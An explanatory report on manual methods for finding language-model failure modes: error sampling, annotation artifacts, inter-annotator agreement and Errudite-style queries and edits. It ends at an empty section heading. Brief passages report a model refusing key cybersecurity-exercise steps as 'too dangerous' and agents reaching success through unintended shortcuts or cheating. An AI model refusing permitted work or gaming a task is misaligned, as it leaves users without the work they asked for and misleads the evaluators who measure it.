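# How failure modes in language models were found before automated slice discovery

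## What a failure mode is and why test accuracy hides it

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce or classify language. A failure mode is a describable kind of input on which the model systematically makes mistakes, such as questions that contain a negation or reviews written in Spanish. Software that proposes candidate failure modes has existed since the late 2010s. People found them by hand before then and still do.

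Developers usually report a model's held-out accuracy. They train the model on most of a set of labelled examples, where each label is the answer that the makers of the dataset recorded as correct, and then measure the share of the remaining examples that the model gets right. This guards against a model that has only memorised its training examples, but it is much less useful for finding where the errors fall.

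### How an average absorbs a bad slice

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer tests a model on 2,000 held-out examples and it gets 1,840 right, or 92%. Suppose also that 100 of the examples contain a negation, and the model gets 60 of those wrong. It then makes its other 100 errors on the remaining 1,900 examples, an error rate of 5.3%. If it had the same error rate on negation, it would make about 105 errors in all and score 94.7%. Failing on most of the negated examples therefore lowers accuracy by 2.7 points, and a developer who sees only the 92% cannot tell this model from one whose 160 errors are scattered at random.

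The negated examples form a slice, meaning a subset of a dataset picked out by a shared property. The error rate of a slice S is

e(S) = (examples in S that the model gets wrong) ÷ (examples in S),

which here is 60 ÷ 100, or 60%. If the slice makes up a share p of the data, the overall error rate is

p × e(S) + (1 − p) × e(rest) = 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.053 ≈ 0.08.

Even if the model gets every example in the slice wrong, the slice adds only p to the total error, in this case five points. But p is the slice's share of the held-out data, which may differ from its share of users' inputs. If 40% of users' inputs contained a negation, the same model would be correct about 73% of the time.

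Real scores show similar gaps. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) broke down the results of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on the MATH benchmark of mathematics problems. The model solved 75.1% of the problems on combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that apply trigonometry to geometric relationships.

### When a group of errors counts as a failure mode

Definitions differ on how bad a slice has to be. *Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2022) calls a slice an error slice if the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen threshold. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) requires the model to do worse on the slice than on everything outside it, by more than a chosen margin. The invented negation slice qualifies under either rule. The two rules can give different results for a model that is poor at everything, because all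 its slices may fall below the threshold while none is much worse than the rest. The comparison is probably more useful for finding failure modes, since a model that fails everywhere needs more than a list of weak spots.

The size of a slice also matters, because a small slice can have a high error rate by chance. If a model errs at random on 8% of inputs and its test set is divided into slices of 20 examples, about one slice in fourteen will contain at least four errors, an apparent error rate of 20% or more. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) warned in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* that anyone who searches for the worst slices will turn up small ones that only look bad.

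A slice is a set of examples already collected, whereas a failure mode is a claim about a kind of input, including inputs nobody has collected yet. In *ProbeLLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a failure mode from a failure case, which is a single input that the model gets wrong. They say the cases in a failure mode should share an error mechanism or underlying cause, not just a topic.

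In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-5 for a one-word answer on whether London or Montreal is further north, and it wrongly answered Montreal. It also wrongly answered that a move from Ulaanbaatar to Paris is a move south. Zhang and colleagues wondered whether the model tends to place colder cities further north. Both errors fit that explanation, but they also fit the explanation that the model makes mistakes when it has to answer in one word. To test these explanations, someone would need to ask about many pairs of cities, with and without the one-word limit, and compare the error rate when the colder city is further south with the rate when it is not.

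### The three tasks behind most of the early work

Most of the manual methods were developed around three tasks. In one of them, natural language inference (NLI), the model reads a text, called the premise, and a statement, called the hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (labelled "neutral"). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the best-known dataset for the task, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). In one of its examples, the premise is "A soccer game with multiple males playing", the hypothesis is "Some men are playing a sport", and the label is entailment. For the same premise, a hypothesis that the home side is winning would be neutral, and one that the pitch is empty would be a contradiction.

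The second task is answering questions about a passage. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) from Wikipedia articles. It includes a paragraph on the weather with the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" The model must answer with a stretch of text from the paragraph, in this case the single word "gravity".

Sentiment analysis classifies the opinion a text expresses as positive, negative or, in many versions, neutral. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses "I despised that aircraft" as a plainly negative example.

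Researchers usually fine-tuned a model for one of these tasks, meaning they took a model already trained on general text and trained it further on labelled examples. Crowdworkers, who are paid per small job through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, wrote or labelled many of those examples.

Accuracy on such a task needs to be compared with a baseline, usually the accuracy reached by always giving the most common label (the majority baseline). On the SNLI test set, where the three labels are almost equally common, the majority baseline is 34.3%.

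### Why held-out data share the training data's biases

Held-out examples are new to the model, but they normally come from the same source as the training examples. About 2,500 crowdworkers contributed to SNLI. Bowman and colleagues showed them photo captions and gave them all the same instructions, which were to write one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. They then split the resulting pairs into 550,152 for training and 10,000 each for development and testing. They kept each caption in only one part, but the same writing habits could appear in all three. If many workers made false sentences by adding "not" to true ones, "not" signals contradiction in the test set as well as in the training set.

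*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reported this habit and several others. Such habits leave patterns in the examples that give away the label, which the paper calls annotation artifacts. A simple classifier that saw only the hypotheses reached 67.0% accuracy on the SNLI test set, almost twice the majority baseline. A model can therefore get much of its test accuracy without doing the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the general name "shortcuts" to decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions.

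Splitting the data at random doesn't stop a model from scoring well by using superficial patterns, because a random split spreads those patterns evenly over the training and test sets. *Investigating Biases in Textual Entailment Datasets* (2019) instead recommends deliberately giving the two sets different distributions, so that a superficial link between hypothesis and label no longer helps the model at test time.

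The problem has persisted since the models of that period. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examined a widely used collection of true and fake news articles. The true ones all come from a single news agency, Reuters, and the fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A simple word-counting classifier reached an F1 score of 0.99 on held-out articles (F1 combines the share of fake articles a classifier catches with the share of its "fake" labels that are correct; 1 is perfect). Verma then removed the agency's name, the topic field and the duplicate articles, but the score fell only to 0.98, because house style is present throughout the text. On a separately built set of political claims, the same kind of classifier ranked true against false barely better than chance, and so did a fine-tuned language model. Neither beat the baseline of always guessing the more common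 label. The score of 0.99 gave no indication of this drop, though part of it may reflect the change from whole articles to short claims.

### Faults in the dataset and faults in the model

In the news collection, the failure comes from the data, because training rewarded the model for learning to recognise Reuters. In other cases the data are sound and the model gets them wrong. The remedy depends on whether the problem is in the data or the model. If a model's apparent errors are really wrong labels, a developer who retrains it to fix them will make it worse.

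d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, came across both kinds in one experiment. They ran a sentiment model on 20,000 Amazon reviews, taking the star rating as the label. One slice consisted of reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently called negative. Its fine-tuning had covered only English sentences, so this is a fault in the model, whatever one thinks of the people who chose its training data. They also looked at the individual reviews on which the model was most confidently wrong, and nearly all of those turned out to be mislabelled. One reviewer had called a CD "a waste of money" and still given it four or five stars. There the model was right and the label wrong.

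Wrong labels and annotation artifacts are both dataset faults, but wrong labels lower a good model's score, while artifacts inflate scores. Gururangan and colleagues stress that artifacts don't make any particular example incorrect. The problem is the overall mix, in which negation appears in too many contradictions and too few entailments. A dataset fault can also become a model fault, because a model fine-tuned on that mix may learn to answer "contradiction" whenever the input contains "not". This failure mode shows only on inputs from other sources.

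### Four ways of looking by hand

Most people would begin by reading errors, because this requires only the results they already have. They take a sample of held-out examples that the model got wrong, each with the model's answer and the label, then sort the examples into named categories and count them. Each category is a candidate failure mode. Readers will also notice wrong labels. Artifacts are much harder to find this way, because they usually lead to correct answers on held-out data, and the sample contains only errors. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) add in *Errudite* that sorting a small sample by personal judgement can lead to biased and incomplete conclusions.

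A partial-input probe tests for clues to the label that don't show up in a model's errors. It removes part of every example in a dataset, trains a fresh model on what remains, and compares that model's accuracy with the majority baseline. In NLI, the premise is removed, and the test is called a hypothesis-only probe. The procedure doesn't use the model that the developer cares about, so high accuracy is evidence about the dataset. A further experiment is needed to establish whether a particular model exploits the clues.

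A tester who suspects a weakness, from either source or from general knowledge of language, can write a behavioural test. The test is a set of inputs aimed at one skill, each with an expected output. Running a model on these inputs gives a failure rate for that skill, and the tester needs no access to the model's training data or internal workings. Because the tester writes new inputs, they need not share the habits of the original crowdworkers, so the test can expose faults that raise accuracy on the held-out set. Ribeiro and colleagues found that sentiment models with held-out accuracies of 92.7% and 94.8% still failed most of the sentences in some tests of negation. The method is limited because testers only write tests for weaknesses they have thought of.

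Adversarial data collection uses other people's ideas for making a model err. Crowdworkers or specialists write examples while a live model answers them. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes an NLI version in which a writer receives a text and a target label and must supply a hypothesis that the model will misclassify. Other people then check the writer's label to keep out wrong labels, so the errors that remain are mostly faults in the model. The method produces a set of validated errors, meaning those on which the checkers agree with the writer, and the rate at which writers succeed. Because the errors are collected as single cases, someone still has to read them and work out what they have in common.

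### What "before" means here

Automated slice discovery uses software to propose slices with high error rates, usually by grouping examples that a model represents similarly. It was introduced for tabular data in the late 2010s, with Chung and colleagues' Slice Finder, and for images and text in the early 2020s, with systems such as Spotlight and Domino.

People kept using the manual methods after automated slice discovery appeared, so "before" in this report's title means only that the manual methods were invented first. In 2022, Hua and colleagues found little research on automatic slice detection for language tasks, and manual analysis was still the usual practice. The newer software also still needs people. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) points out that a discovered slice can mislead, because a model may do badly on the examples the software grouped together but well on the full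 set of examples of the same concept. It treats automated discovery as a source of hypotheses, which people then check on slices they define themselves. Zhang and colleagues proposed a procedure in 2025 in which software picks out errors that may belong together and a human annotator confirms or rejects each one.

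## Reading a sample of errors by hand

The usual procedure for reading errors has six steps:

1. Run the model on held-out examples and draw a random sample of the ones it gets wrong.
2. Read each error next to its label and write a short note on what went wrong.
3. Merge similar notes into named categories.
4. Have a second person sort the same errors into those categories without seeing the first person's choices.
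5. Count the errors in each category.
6. Rank the categories by how much it would help to fix them.

A spreadsheet is enough to keep track of the errors. *Carrying out error analysis*, a lesson from Andrew Ng's online course on deep learning, describes one for a program that recognises cats in pictures. It has a row for each of about 100 misclassified pictures, a column for each suspected cause, such as dogs, big cats or blurred images, and space for comments.

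A column for wrong labels is worth adding, since they can be common among apparent errors. For *MemTrace* (2026), annotators read the apparent failures of four systems that store and look up information for a language model, stopping at 40 real failures per system. In another 67 cases the dataset's annotation was wrong, and in 3 a language model acting as judge had marked the answer wrongly. So 70 of the 230 cases, or 30%, were not system failures.

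Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues (2016) published a typical short analysis in *Bidirectional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*, which introduced the question-answering model BiDAF. They read 50 randomly chosen wrong answers that it gave on SQuAD, counting an answer as wrong unless it matched the recorded one exactly. They attributed half of the errors to imprecise answer boundaries, as when the model answered "1 to 7" and the recorded answer was "articles 1 to 7". Another 14 involved complicated or ambiguous syntax, and 7 were paraphrase problems. Two questions needed outside knowledge, and one needed information from several sentences. In the last error, the model answered "1641-1679" when asked when John Mayow died, because the software that splits text into words had treated the two years as one word.

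The counts limit how much each fix can reduce the error rate. KDnuggets' *Error Analysis to your Rescue* (2018) uses the cat program as an example: if its error rate is 10% and dogs account for 5% of the errors, eliminating those errors lowers the rate only to 9.5%. By this measure, BiDAF's developers should have started with boundary errors, the largest category. But someone who wants to know which articles apply would probably be content with "1 to 7", so a smaller category of more harmful mistakes may deserve priority.

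### How many errors to read

Wu and colleagues surveyed ten papers that analyzed errors by hand, most of them on question answering. The samples ranged from 50 to 200 errors, with a mean of 85.5, and often covered less than 5% of the model's errors.

If 10 of 50 errors fall into a category, the best estimate of the category's share of all errors is 20%. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion estimated from a small sample, runs from about 11% to 33%. For k errors out of n, with q = k/n and z = 1.96, the ends of the interval are

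[q + z²/2n ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n).

A category with 6 of the 50 errors has an interval of 6% to 24%, so we can't tell from the sample which of the two categories is larger. A category that makes up 2% of all errors has about a 36% chance (0.98^50) of not appearing in a sample of 50. A single case rarely looks like a pattern, and the chance of drawing at least two is only 26%.

| Errors read | Interval for a category with 20% of the sample | Chance of missing a category with 2% of all errors |
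|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11% to 33% | 36% |
| 100 | 13% to 29% | 13% |
| 200 | 15% to 26% | 2% |

Fifty errors are enough to discover the biggest problems, since a category that makes up a fifth of all errors will almost always appear in the sample. They are too few to rank problems reliably or to find rare ones. Small percentages from such a sample are also rough. The splitting fault in BiDAF appeared once in 50 errors, which gives an estimate of 2% with an interval of 0.4% to 10.5%. When Wu and colleagues searched all of the model's errors for the same fault, they found 26 cases, or 0.8%.

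Another approach is to keep reading until no new kinds of failure appear. Husain and Shankar, who teach a paid course on the subject, recommend this to developers of AI products in *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (2026), with a minimum of about 100 records of user sessions. This rule adapts the sample size to the product, but it can end the reading too early. If unseen kinds of failure together make up 6% of all failures, there is about a 5% chance that the next 50 failures drawn at random will include none of them.

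Developers who fix the errors they have read tend to improve the model more on those examples than on others. In *Machine Learning Yearning*, Ng (2022) advises splitting a large development set in two and reading examples from only one part, so that the other can be used to measure performance without this bias.

### Choosing categories and labels

A reader can start with a fixed list of categories or develop one from the notes. A fixed list makes models easy to compare, and a second reader can apply it immediately, but it has no place for unexpected problems. Categories developed from the notes can capture such problems, but their meaning may shift as the reading goes on, so the reader has to recheck the early errors.

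*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) used categories that emerged during the analysis of 900 records of language models working as agents, meaning that they carried out multi-step tasks with software tools. The researchers went through the records one model at a time, and when they noticed a new pattern, they checked whether it had also occurred in the earlier models.

Researchers can also start with a draft list of categories and revise it. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) did this for code comments that models had written in five languages. The researchers tried a draft list on 200 files per language, discussed the results among six authors, changed the list and repeated the process on new files. After five rounds the list had stopped changing, and they applied it to a final set of 500 files per language. This method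 probably gives the most trustworthy counts, because the researchers didn't use the final set to develop the categories, but it requires several times as much reading.

The reader must also decide whether an error can have more than one label. With one label per error, the shares add up to 100% and the categories are easy to rank. But many errors have two plausible causes, and the reader then has to choose between them by a rule or by taste. Allowing several labels avoids this choice, but the shares then overlap, so the reader can't add up the gains from fixing two categories.

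Failed agent runs are harder to label, because an early mistake can cause many later ones. *CodeTracer* (2026) studied agents that write software and gave each failed run a single label. Its annotators started from the failed test and worked backwards to the earliest decision that caused the later errors. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) instead let annotators assign one or more failure modes to a run and mark the steps where the critical failure emerged. The earliest mistake is usually the more useful label for a developer deciding what to repair, since repairing it may remove the rest.

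### What a second reader adds

If two people sort the same errors independently, their agreement shows how far the categories depend on who is reading. Some agreement will arise by chance, especially when there are few categories. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two readers each put half of the errors into category A and half into category B, and agree on 80% of them. They would agree on 50% by chance, so κ is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

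To save work, the second reader can label only part of the sample. In *CodeTracer*, two people independently labelled a random 15% of the runs, and their agreement on which step set off the failure was κ = 0.73. Agreement can be much lower. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), six annotators independently marked 18 worked solutions by language models. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error. They agreed on the exact step of the first error only 43% of the time, or 64% if steps one apart count as agreement. This matters because readers who place the error at different steps will often give it different causes.

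hamel.dev's *What’s a minimum viable evaluation setup?* (2025) recommends that one expert who knows the users make the decisions, after reading 20 to 50 outputs whenever the product changes significantly. Relying on a single reader seems reasonable for a small team choosing its next repair, since the team will soon find out whether the repair helped. Published percentages need a second reader, because other people will compare them with their own.

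### Ten attempts to reproduce one analysis

Wu and colleagues tested whether experienced people could reproduce the error categories that Seo and colleagues had used for BiDAF. They recruited four graduate students and six researchers or engineers from industry, each of whom had built one to six question-answering models. The participants read the published analysis, then wrote search queries in a tool called Errudite to find all of BiDAF's errors in a given category.

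Participants' versions of the boundary category covered between 13.8% and 45.2% of BiDAF's errors, with a mean of 30.9%. None reached the 50% that Seo and colleagues had reported, even though participants rated how closely their version matched the original at 4.8 out of 5 on average.

Wu and colleagues describe two of the rival definitions. One participant counted an answer if it was off by at most two words at each end, which covered 22.1% of errors. Another counted an answer if it was not an exact match but its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the right answer, was above 0.7. This covered 13.8%. If the right answer is "gravity" and a model says "under gravity", the model's answer is one word off and meets the first definition, but its F1 is only 0.67, so it fails the second. If the right answer is ten words long and the model leaves off the last three, F1 is 0.82 and the answer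 meets only the second definition. The participants also disagreed about whether the answer's position in the passage mattered or only its wording.

Wadhwa, Chandu and Nyberg (2018) grouped errors differently again in *Comparative Analysis of Neural QA models on SQuAD*. They separated answers that were too long from those that were too short, and put correct answers that differed from the reference answer in something like a unit in a third group. Their "too long" group includes any answer that contains the right one, so "1641-1679" seems to belong there, although Seo and colleagues had blamed it on word splitting.

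Participants reproduced the other categories no more closely. For errors that needed several sentences, their versions averaged 13.5% of all errors, against 2% in the original, and they rated the faithfulness of their versions at only 2.8. Part of that gap may arise because Seo and colleagues put each error in one class, while the participants' groups could overlap. Wu and colleagues had written the query for paraphrase problems themselves, but six participants disagreed with the example in the original paper. Some took the category to mean that the question and the passage used different words for the same thing, while others took it to mean that the model's answer was a paraphrase of the right one.

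Newer models have overtaken BiDAF, but the difficulty applies to any model because it comes from the words people use for categories. The boundary groups differed by 31 percentage points, even though the participants were highly confident. Reading more errors would not narrow that range. A definition such as "off by at most two words at each end" at least lets a second reader apply the same test.

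### Why errors alone can mislead

A sample of errors doesn't show how common a feature is among the examples that the model gets right. Let q be a slice's share of the errors, p its share of all the data and e the overall error rate. The slice's own error rate is then

e(S) = q × e ÷ p.

Reading only the errors gives an estimate of q but not of p. In the invented negation example, q was 60 ÷ 160, or 37.5%, and the formula gives an error rate of 0.375 × 0.08 ÷ 0.05 = 60%. Suppose 37.5% of the errors are also long sentences, and long sentences make up 40% of the data. Their error rate is 7.5%, slightly below the 8% average. Length and negation would look equally important to someone who read only the errors. Wu and colleagues saw this mistake with BiDAF. Participants who had blamed distracting names in the passage dropped or revised that explanation after they also counted the correct answers.

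One remedy is to sample from all the examples. Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) did so in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*. In this task, a model reads a news article and a summary sentence with one name removed, and has to supply the name. Software has replaced all names with codes, so the model must rely on the article. Chen and colleagues drew 100 examples at random from the CNN development set and sorted them into six categories. If an example fit several categories, they put it in the one listed first. They then counted how many examples each of their two systems had answered correctly.

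| Category | What the example is like | Examples | Classifier correct | Neural network correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The words around the gap also appear in the article | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Paraphrasing | One sentence in the article says the same in other words | 41 | 32 | 39 |
| Partial clue | Only some words or ideas overlap | 19 | 14 | 17 |
| Multiple sentences | The answer requires combining sentences | 2 | 1 | 1 |
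| Coreference errors | The software mixed up who or what a name refers to | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Ambiguous or very hard | People could not answer with confidence | 17 | 2 | 1 |

The neural network made 26 errors, and 21 of them were in the last two categories, where the fault lies mainly with the data. Someone could have learned this by reading only the errors, but reading the full sample also showed that the network got 39 of 41 paraphrases right and that most of its lead over the simpler classifier came from them. Because a quarter of the examples were faulty or too hard, Chen and colleagues concluded that accuracy much above 75% was unlikely and that the network was already close to the best possible result.

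Their sample supports that conclusion only loosely. The Wilson interval for 25 out of 100 runs from 18% to 34%, which would put the ceiling between 66% and 82%, not counting lucky guesses. The category for multiple sentences has only two examples, so we can learn almost nothing about either system from it. Chen and colleagues called their classification rough, but they published the category and file name of every example, so anyone can repeat the labelling.

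A model that writes out its reasoning can make a mistake and still reach the right answer. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, 24 of the 154 solutions with the right answer contained a mistake in the reasoning. A reader who had sampled only wrong answers would have missed all 24. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) recommend reading passes as well as fails, including successes that took suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found an unintended shortcut.

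### How developers read outputs now

Reading by hand is still common, though often less orderly than the six steps. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on large language models. Twelve said they began with "vibe checks", trying out the system informally and judging its answers by feel. Only three could explain at all clearly what they did in these checks. One of the more systematic participants, who was developing a creative writing assistant, ran the same kind of prompt for different characters and scored each result out of ten in a large spreadsheet.

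Unlike the readers of SQuAD errors, these developers usually have no recorded right answer for a story or a chatbot's reply, so they have to decide what counts as an error before sorting the errors. Seventeen of the 19 also had trouble turning their results into improvements. For example, a tester told one team that its chatbot seemed patronising, but the comment did not make clear whether to change the tone of the instructions, the length of the replies or something else.

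Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, recommend much the same procedure as the older studies: write free-form notes, group them, count the groups and repeat. They suggest noting the first failure in each record. Records have grown longer, and those in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* typically ran to tens of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words). Dubois and colleagues suggest reading some records in full and only the beginning and end of others.

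Dubois and colleagues also describe a model that did unexpectedly badly on a set of cybersecurity exercises. When they read some of its low-scoring attempts, they found that it had sometimes refused key steps, calling them "too dangerous". A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few more refusals but missed those worded differently. The low score therefore partly reflected the model's unwillingness rather than its skill. Dubois and colleagues treat such reading as a way to form hypotheses, which then need to be checked with a systematic count.

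Language models now do some of the reading. For *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 proposed a description and category for each of 1,000 errors, while people reviewed every proposed change to the list of categories and did the final grouping. This sample was five times the largest in the survey by Wu and colleagues. A model can group errors in ways that hide what matters to users. hamel.dev's *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025) gives the example of users who keep complaining of "lag" while the model files their complaints under general performance issues. Husain and Shankar advise people to annotate at least 30 records before seeing any suggestions, because early suggestions can bias their judgement.

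*Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes a tool that updates the categories while a person annotates and uses the labels so far to choose which record to show next. This may uncover rare failures sooner than random sampling. But the selected records are not a random sample, so their counts don't estimate how common each failure is. A developer who wants to rank the categories still needs to draw some records at random.

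## Checking an explanation of errors against the whole dataset

Someone who reads a sample of errors usually has an idea of what causes them, but several explanations may fit the same errors. Wu and colleagues built their tool Errudite around three principles for testing an explanation. The user first defines which examples the explanation applies to, precisely enough for a computer to select them. The tool then applies this definition to the whole dataset, including examples the model gets right. Finally, the user edits the suspected cause in the selected examples and checks whether the model's answers change.

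### Writing an explanation as a query

A second person can't tell from "the model is bad on long questions" which questions to look at. In Errudite's query language, the user has to write something like `length(q) > 20`, which selects questions of more than 20 tokens. Here `q`, the question, is a target, a part of the example that a query can refer to. Other targets are the passage (`c`, for context), the recorded right answer (`g`, for ground truth) and model m's answer (`p(m)`, for prediction). `length` is an attribute extractor, which computes a property of a target. Another, `ENT`, returns the type of an entity, such as a person, a date or a number. Operators such as `>`, `==` (equals) and `!=` (does not equal) turn these properties into conditions.

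Four of the ten experts in the study by Wu and colleagues independently suspected that distractors mislead BiDAF, meaning that it recognises what type of answer a question needs but picks the wrong item of that type. For example, one question asks who created the 2005 theme for the television series *Doctor Who*. The passage mentions John Debney, who arranged the theme in 1996, and Murray Gold, who did so in 2005, and BiDAF chose Debney.

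The query for this explanation has four conditions. Each row of the table adds one condition, and the last column gives the share of the remaining questions that BiDAF answered exactly right.

| Condition | Plain English | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| None | All questions | 68% |
| `ENT(g) != ""` | The right answer is an entity | 80% |
| `count(token(c, pattern=ENT(g))) > count(token(g, pattern=ENT(g)))` | The passage has more words of that type than the right answer has, so it contains a possible distractor | 79% |
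| `ENT(g) == ENT(p(m))` | BiDAF's answer is of the same type as the right answer | 88% |
| `f1(m) == 0` | BiDAF's answer has no words in common with the right answer | 0% |

### Counting the correct answers too

The full query selects 192 errors, or 5.7% of all BiDAF's errors. These all match what the explanation predicts, but looking only at them can't confirm it. The query's last condition selects only errors, and a model that fails for some other reason will also sometimes answer with another name. The explanation could therefore account for up to 192 errors. Even correcting all of them would raise accuracy only from 68% to about 70%.

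The rows above are more informative. Accuracy on questions about entities is 80%, and it is 79% when the passage contains a possible distractor, so distractors don't seem to make questions much harder. This comparison somewhat understates their effect, because the 80% includes the questions with distractors. If four fifths of entity questions had distractors, for example, accuracy on the rest would be 84%.

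Wu and colleagues also cite the 88% as a sign that BiDAF handles distractors well. This is weaker evidence, because the condition depends on BiDAF's own answer. An exactly right answer always has the right type, so the condition removes only wrong answers, which necessarily raises accuracy.

### Editing out the suspected cause

To test whether the distractors caused the 192 errors, Wu and colleagues used a rewrite rule, `rewrite(c, STRING(p(m)) → "#")`. It replaces BiDAF's wrong answer in the passage with the symbol "#", so that "John Debney" becomes "#". They then ran BiDAF again on the edited passages:

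- In 91 cases (47%, which the paper rounds up to 48%), BiDAF now gave the right answer.
- In 56 cases (29%), it gave a different wrong answer, almost always another distractor.
- In 45 cases (23%), it chose the same place in the passage, which now contained the "#".

In the 91 corrected cases, BiDAF would not have made the error without the distractor. The 56 cases also fit the explanation, since BiDAF's answer changed from one distractor to another. In the other 45, something else must have caused the error, perhaps the surrounding words. Distractors therefore seem to contribute to most of the errors in this group, even though BiDAF usually answers correctly when they are present.

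However, some errors would disappear whatever their cause, because deleting any wrong answer leaves the model with one fewer to choose. A useful comparison would be the same edit on errors where BiDAF's wrong answer was of a different type from the right one. If about 47% of those errors also disappeared, the shared type would not matter much.

An edit can also provide evidence against an explanation that looks obvious. Wu and colleagues had found 26 errors when they searched for the word-splitting fault, including several like "1641-1679", where a dash joins two years. They wrote a rule that puts spaces around the dash, and it changed 13 of the 26 passages. BiDAF then answered 4 of the 13 correctly, repeated its original wrong answer in 5 and gave a new wrong answer in 4, so word splitting was not the only cause.

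### What experts found with the tool

In the study's exploration task, which was part of a 90-minute session, the ten participants used Errudite to analyse BiDAF freely while thinking aloud. They reported an average of 2.1 findings each. One participant confirmed that BiDAF often errs when a sentence without the answer shares many words with the question. Such cases made up about 18% of its errors.

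Another person noticed that BiDAF gave overlong answers to "why" questions and suspected that the wording of the questions was the cause. He wrote a rule that made these questions start with "What is the reason that". Of the 151 reworded questions, 46 got shorter answers and 6 got longer ones. The answers improved for 19 questions, so the wording can explain only a small part of the problem.

Participants rated the importance of their findings at 3.7 out of 5 and their confidence in them at 4.0. They gave Errudite 4.9 for making the findings easier to discover than existing methods did. They were rating their own work, and the study had no control group, so we can't tell how much they would have found in the same time with their usual tools. All of them were experienced, and beginners might find less. Participants rated the rewrite rules at only 3.6 for usefulness, compared with 4.8 for the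 query language, and a few worried that edits might have side effects.

According to Errudite's documentation, anyone analysing a new task and model also has to write code to load the dataset and run the model.

### When the software selects the wrong examples

A query's accuracy depends on the software that labels the text. `ENT`, for example, relies on a program that recognises names, and that program makes mistakes.

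Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, tested whether people disagree more about NLI hypotheses that contain words such as "not", "few" or "most". A program tagged 3,113 hypotheses, each with labels from 100 people, and put 555 of them in this group. People disagreed slightly more about those 555. Choi then checked 300 of the tags by hand and estimated that about 11% of the 555 did not belong in the group. For example, the program had included one because of the word "little" in the phrase "little children".

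If such mistakes are random, they only hide part of a real difference. They do more harm if they fall mainly on the hypotheses that people disagree about most. In the worst case, an error rate of 14%, which is within the margin of error of the hand check, would make the difference negligible. The same could happen with BiDAF if unusual names confuse both the model and the program that tags them. A hand check should use the dataset under study, because a tagger's error rate there may differ from its error rate on a standard benchmark.

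Many explanations concern meaning, which rules about words and grammar capture poorly. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* gives the example of a developer who suspects that a toxicity classifier wrongly flags comments about Muslims. A search for "muslim" or "islam" misses comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey. The paper's tool, SemSlicer, instead has a language model answer a yes/no question about every text, such as whether it is related to Muslims. In the most accurate automatic version, a strong model labels eight examples to guide a cheaper model, which then labels the whole dataset.

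This version reached an average F1 of 71.6% on 26 groups whose members were already known. When a person helped write the question, the average rose to 75.9%. Despite its mistakes, the automatic version identified all seven groups on which the tested classifiers did significantly worse than average, with one false alarm. Selecting one group from 6,000 comments cost about $1.70, compared with an estimated $432 for crowdworkers.

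The user still has to know what to ask for. In a case study with one researcher, SemSlicer selected texts about gender, and many of them merely contained words like "she". The researcher then realised they were interested in texts about imbalances of power.

Newer tools apply this approach to records of AI agents. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, helps users turn a vague idea such as "cheating" into detailed instructions, which a language model then applies to the records. The tool that Husain describes rechecks earlier records whenever a reviewer names a new pattern.

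Newer models still need precise definitions. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 look for cases in which a model solving a maths problem noticed a necessary detail and then dropped or misused it. Sonnet and native speakers of the eleven languages in the test agreed almost perfectly on which answers were correct (κ = 0.93), but hardly at all on which errors were of this kind (κ = 0.09). Two sets of human readers agreed fairly well (κ = 0.66). When Beesetty gave Sonnet the same instructions as the people, its agreement with the second set of readers rose from 0.15 to 0.64, which suggests that the original instructions had caused most of the disagreement.

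Labelling mistakes can also lead to wrong conclusions about differences between groups. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 2,361 social science hypotheses on texts labelled by language models. Even with the best models they tried, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong. Using 100 human labels kept false positives to around 10%, but such a small sample will miss many real differences.

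### When an edit changes too much

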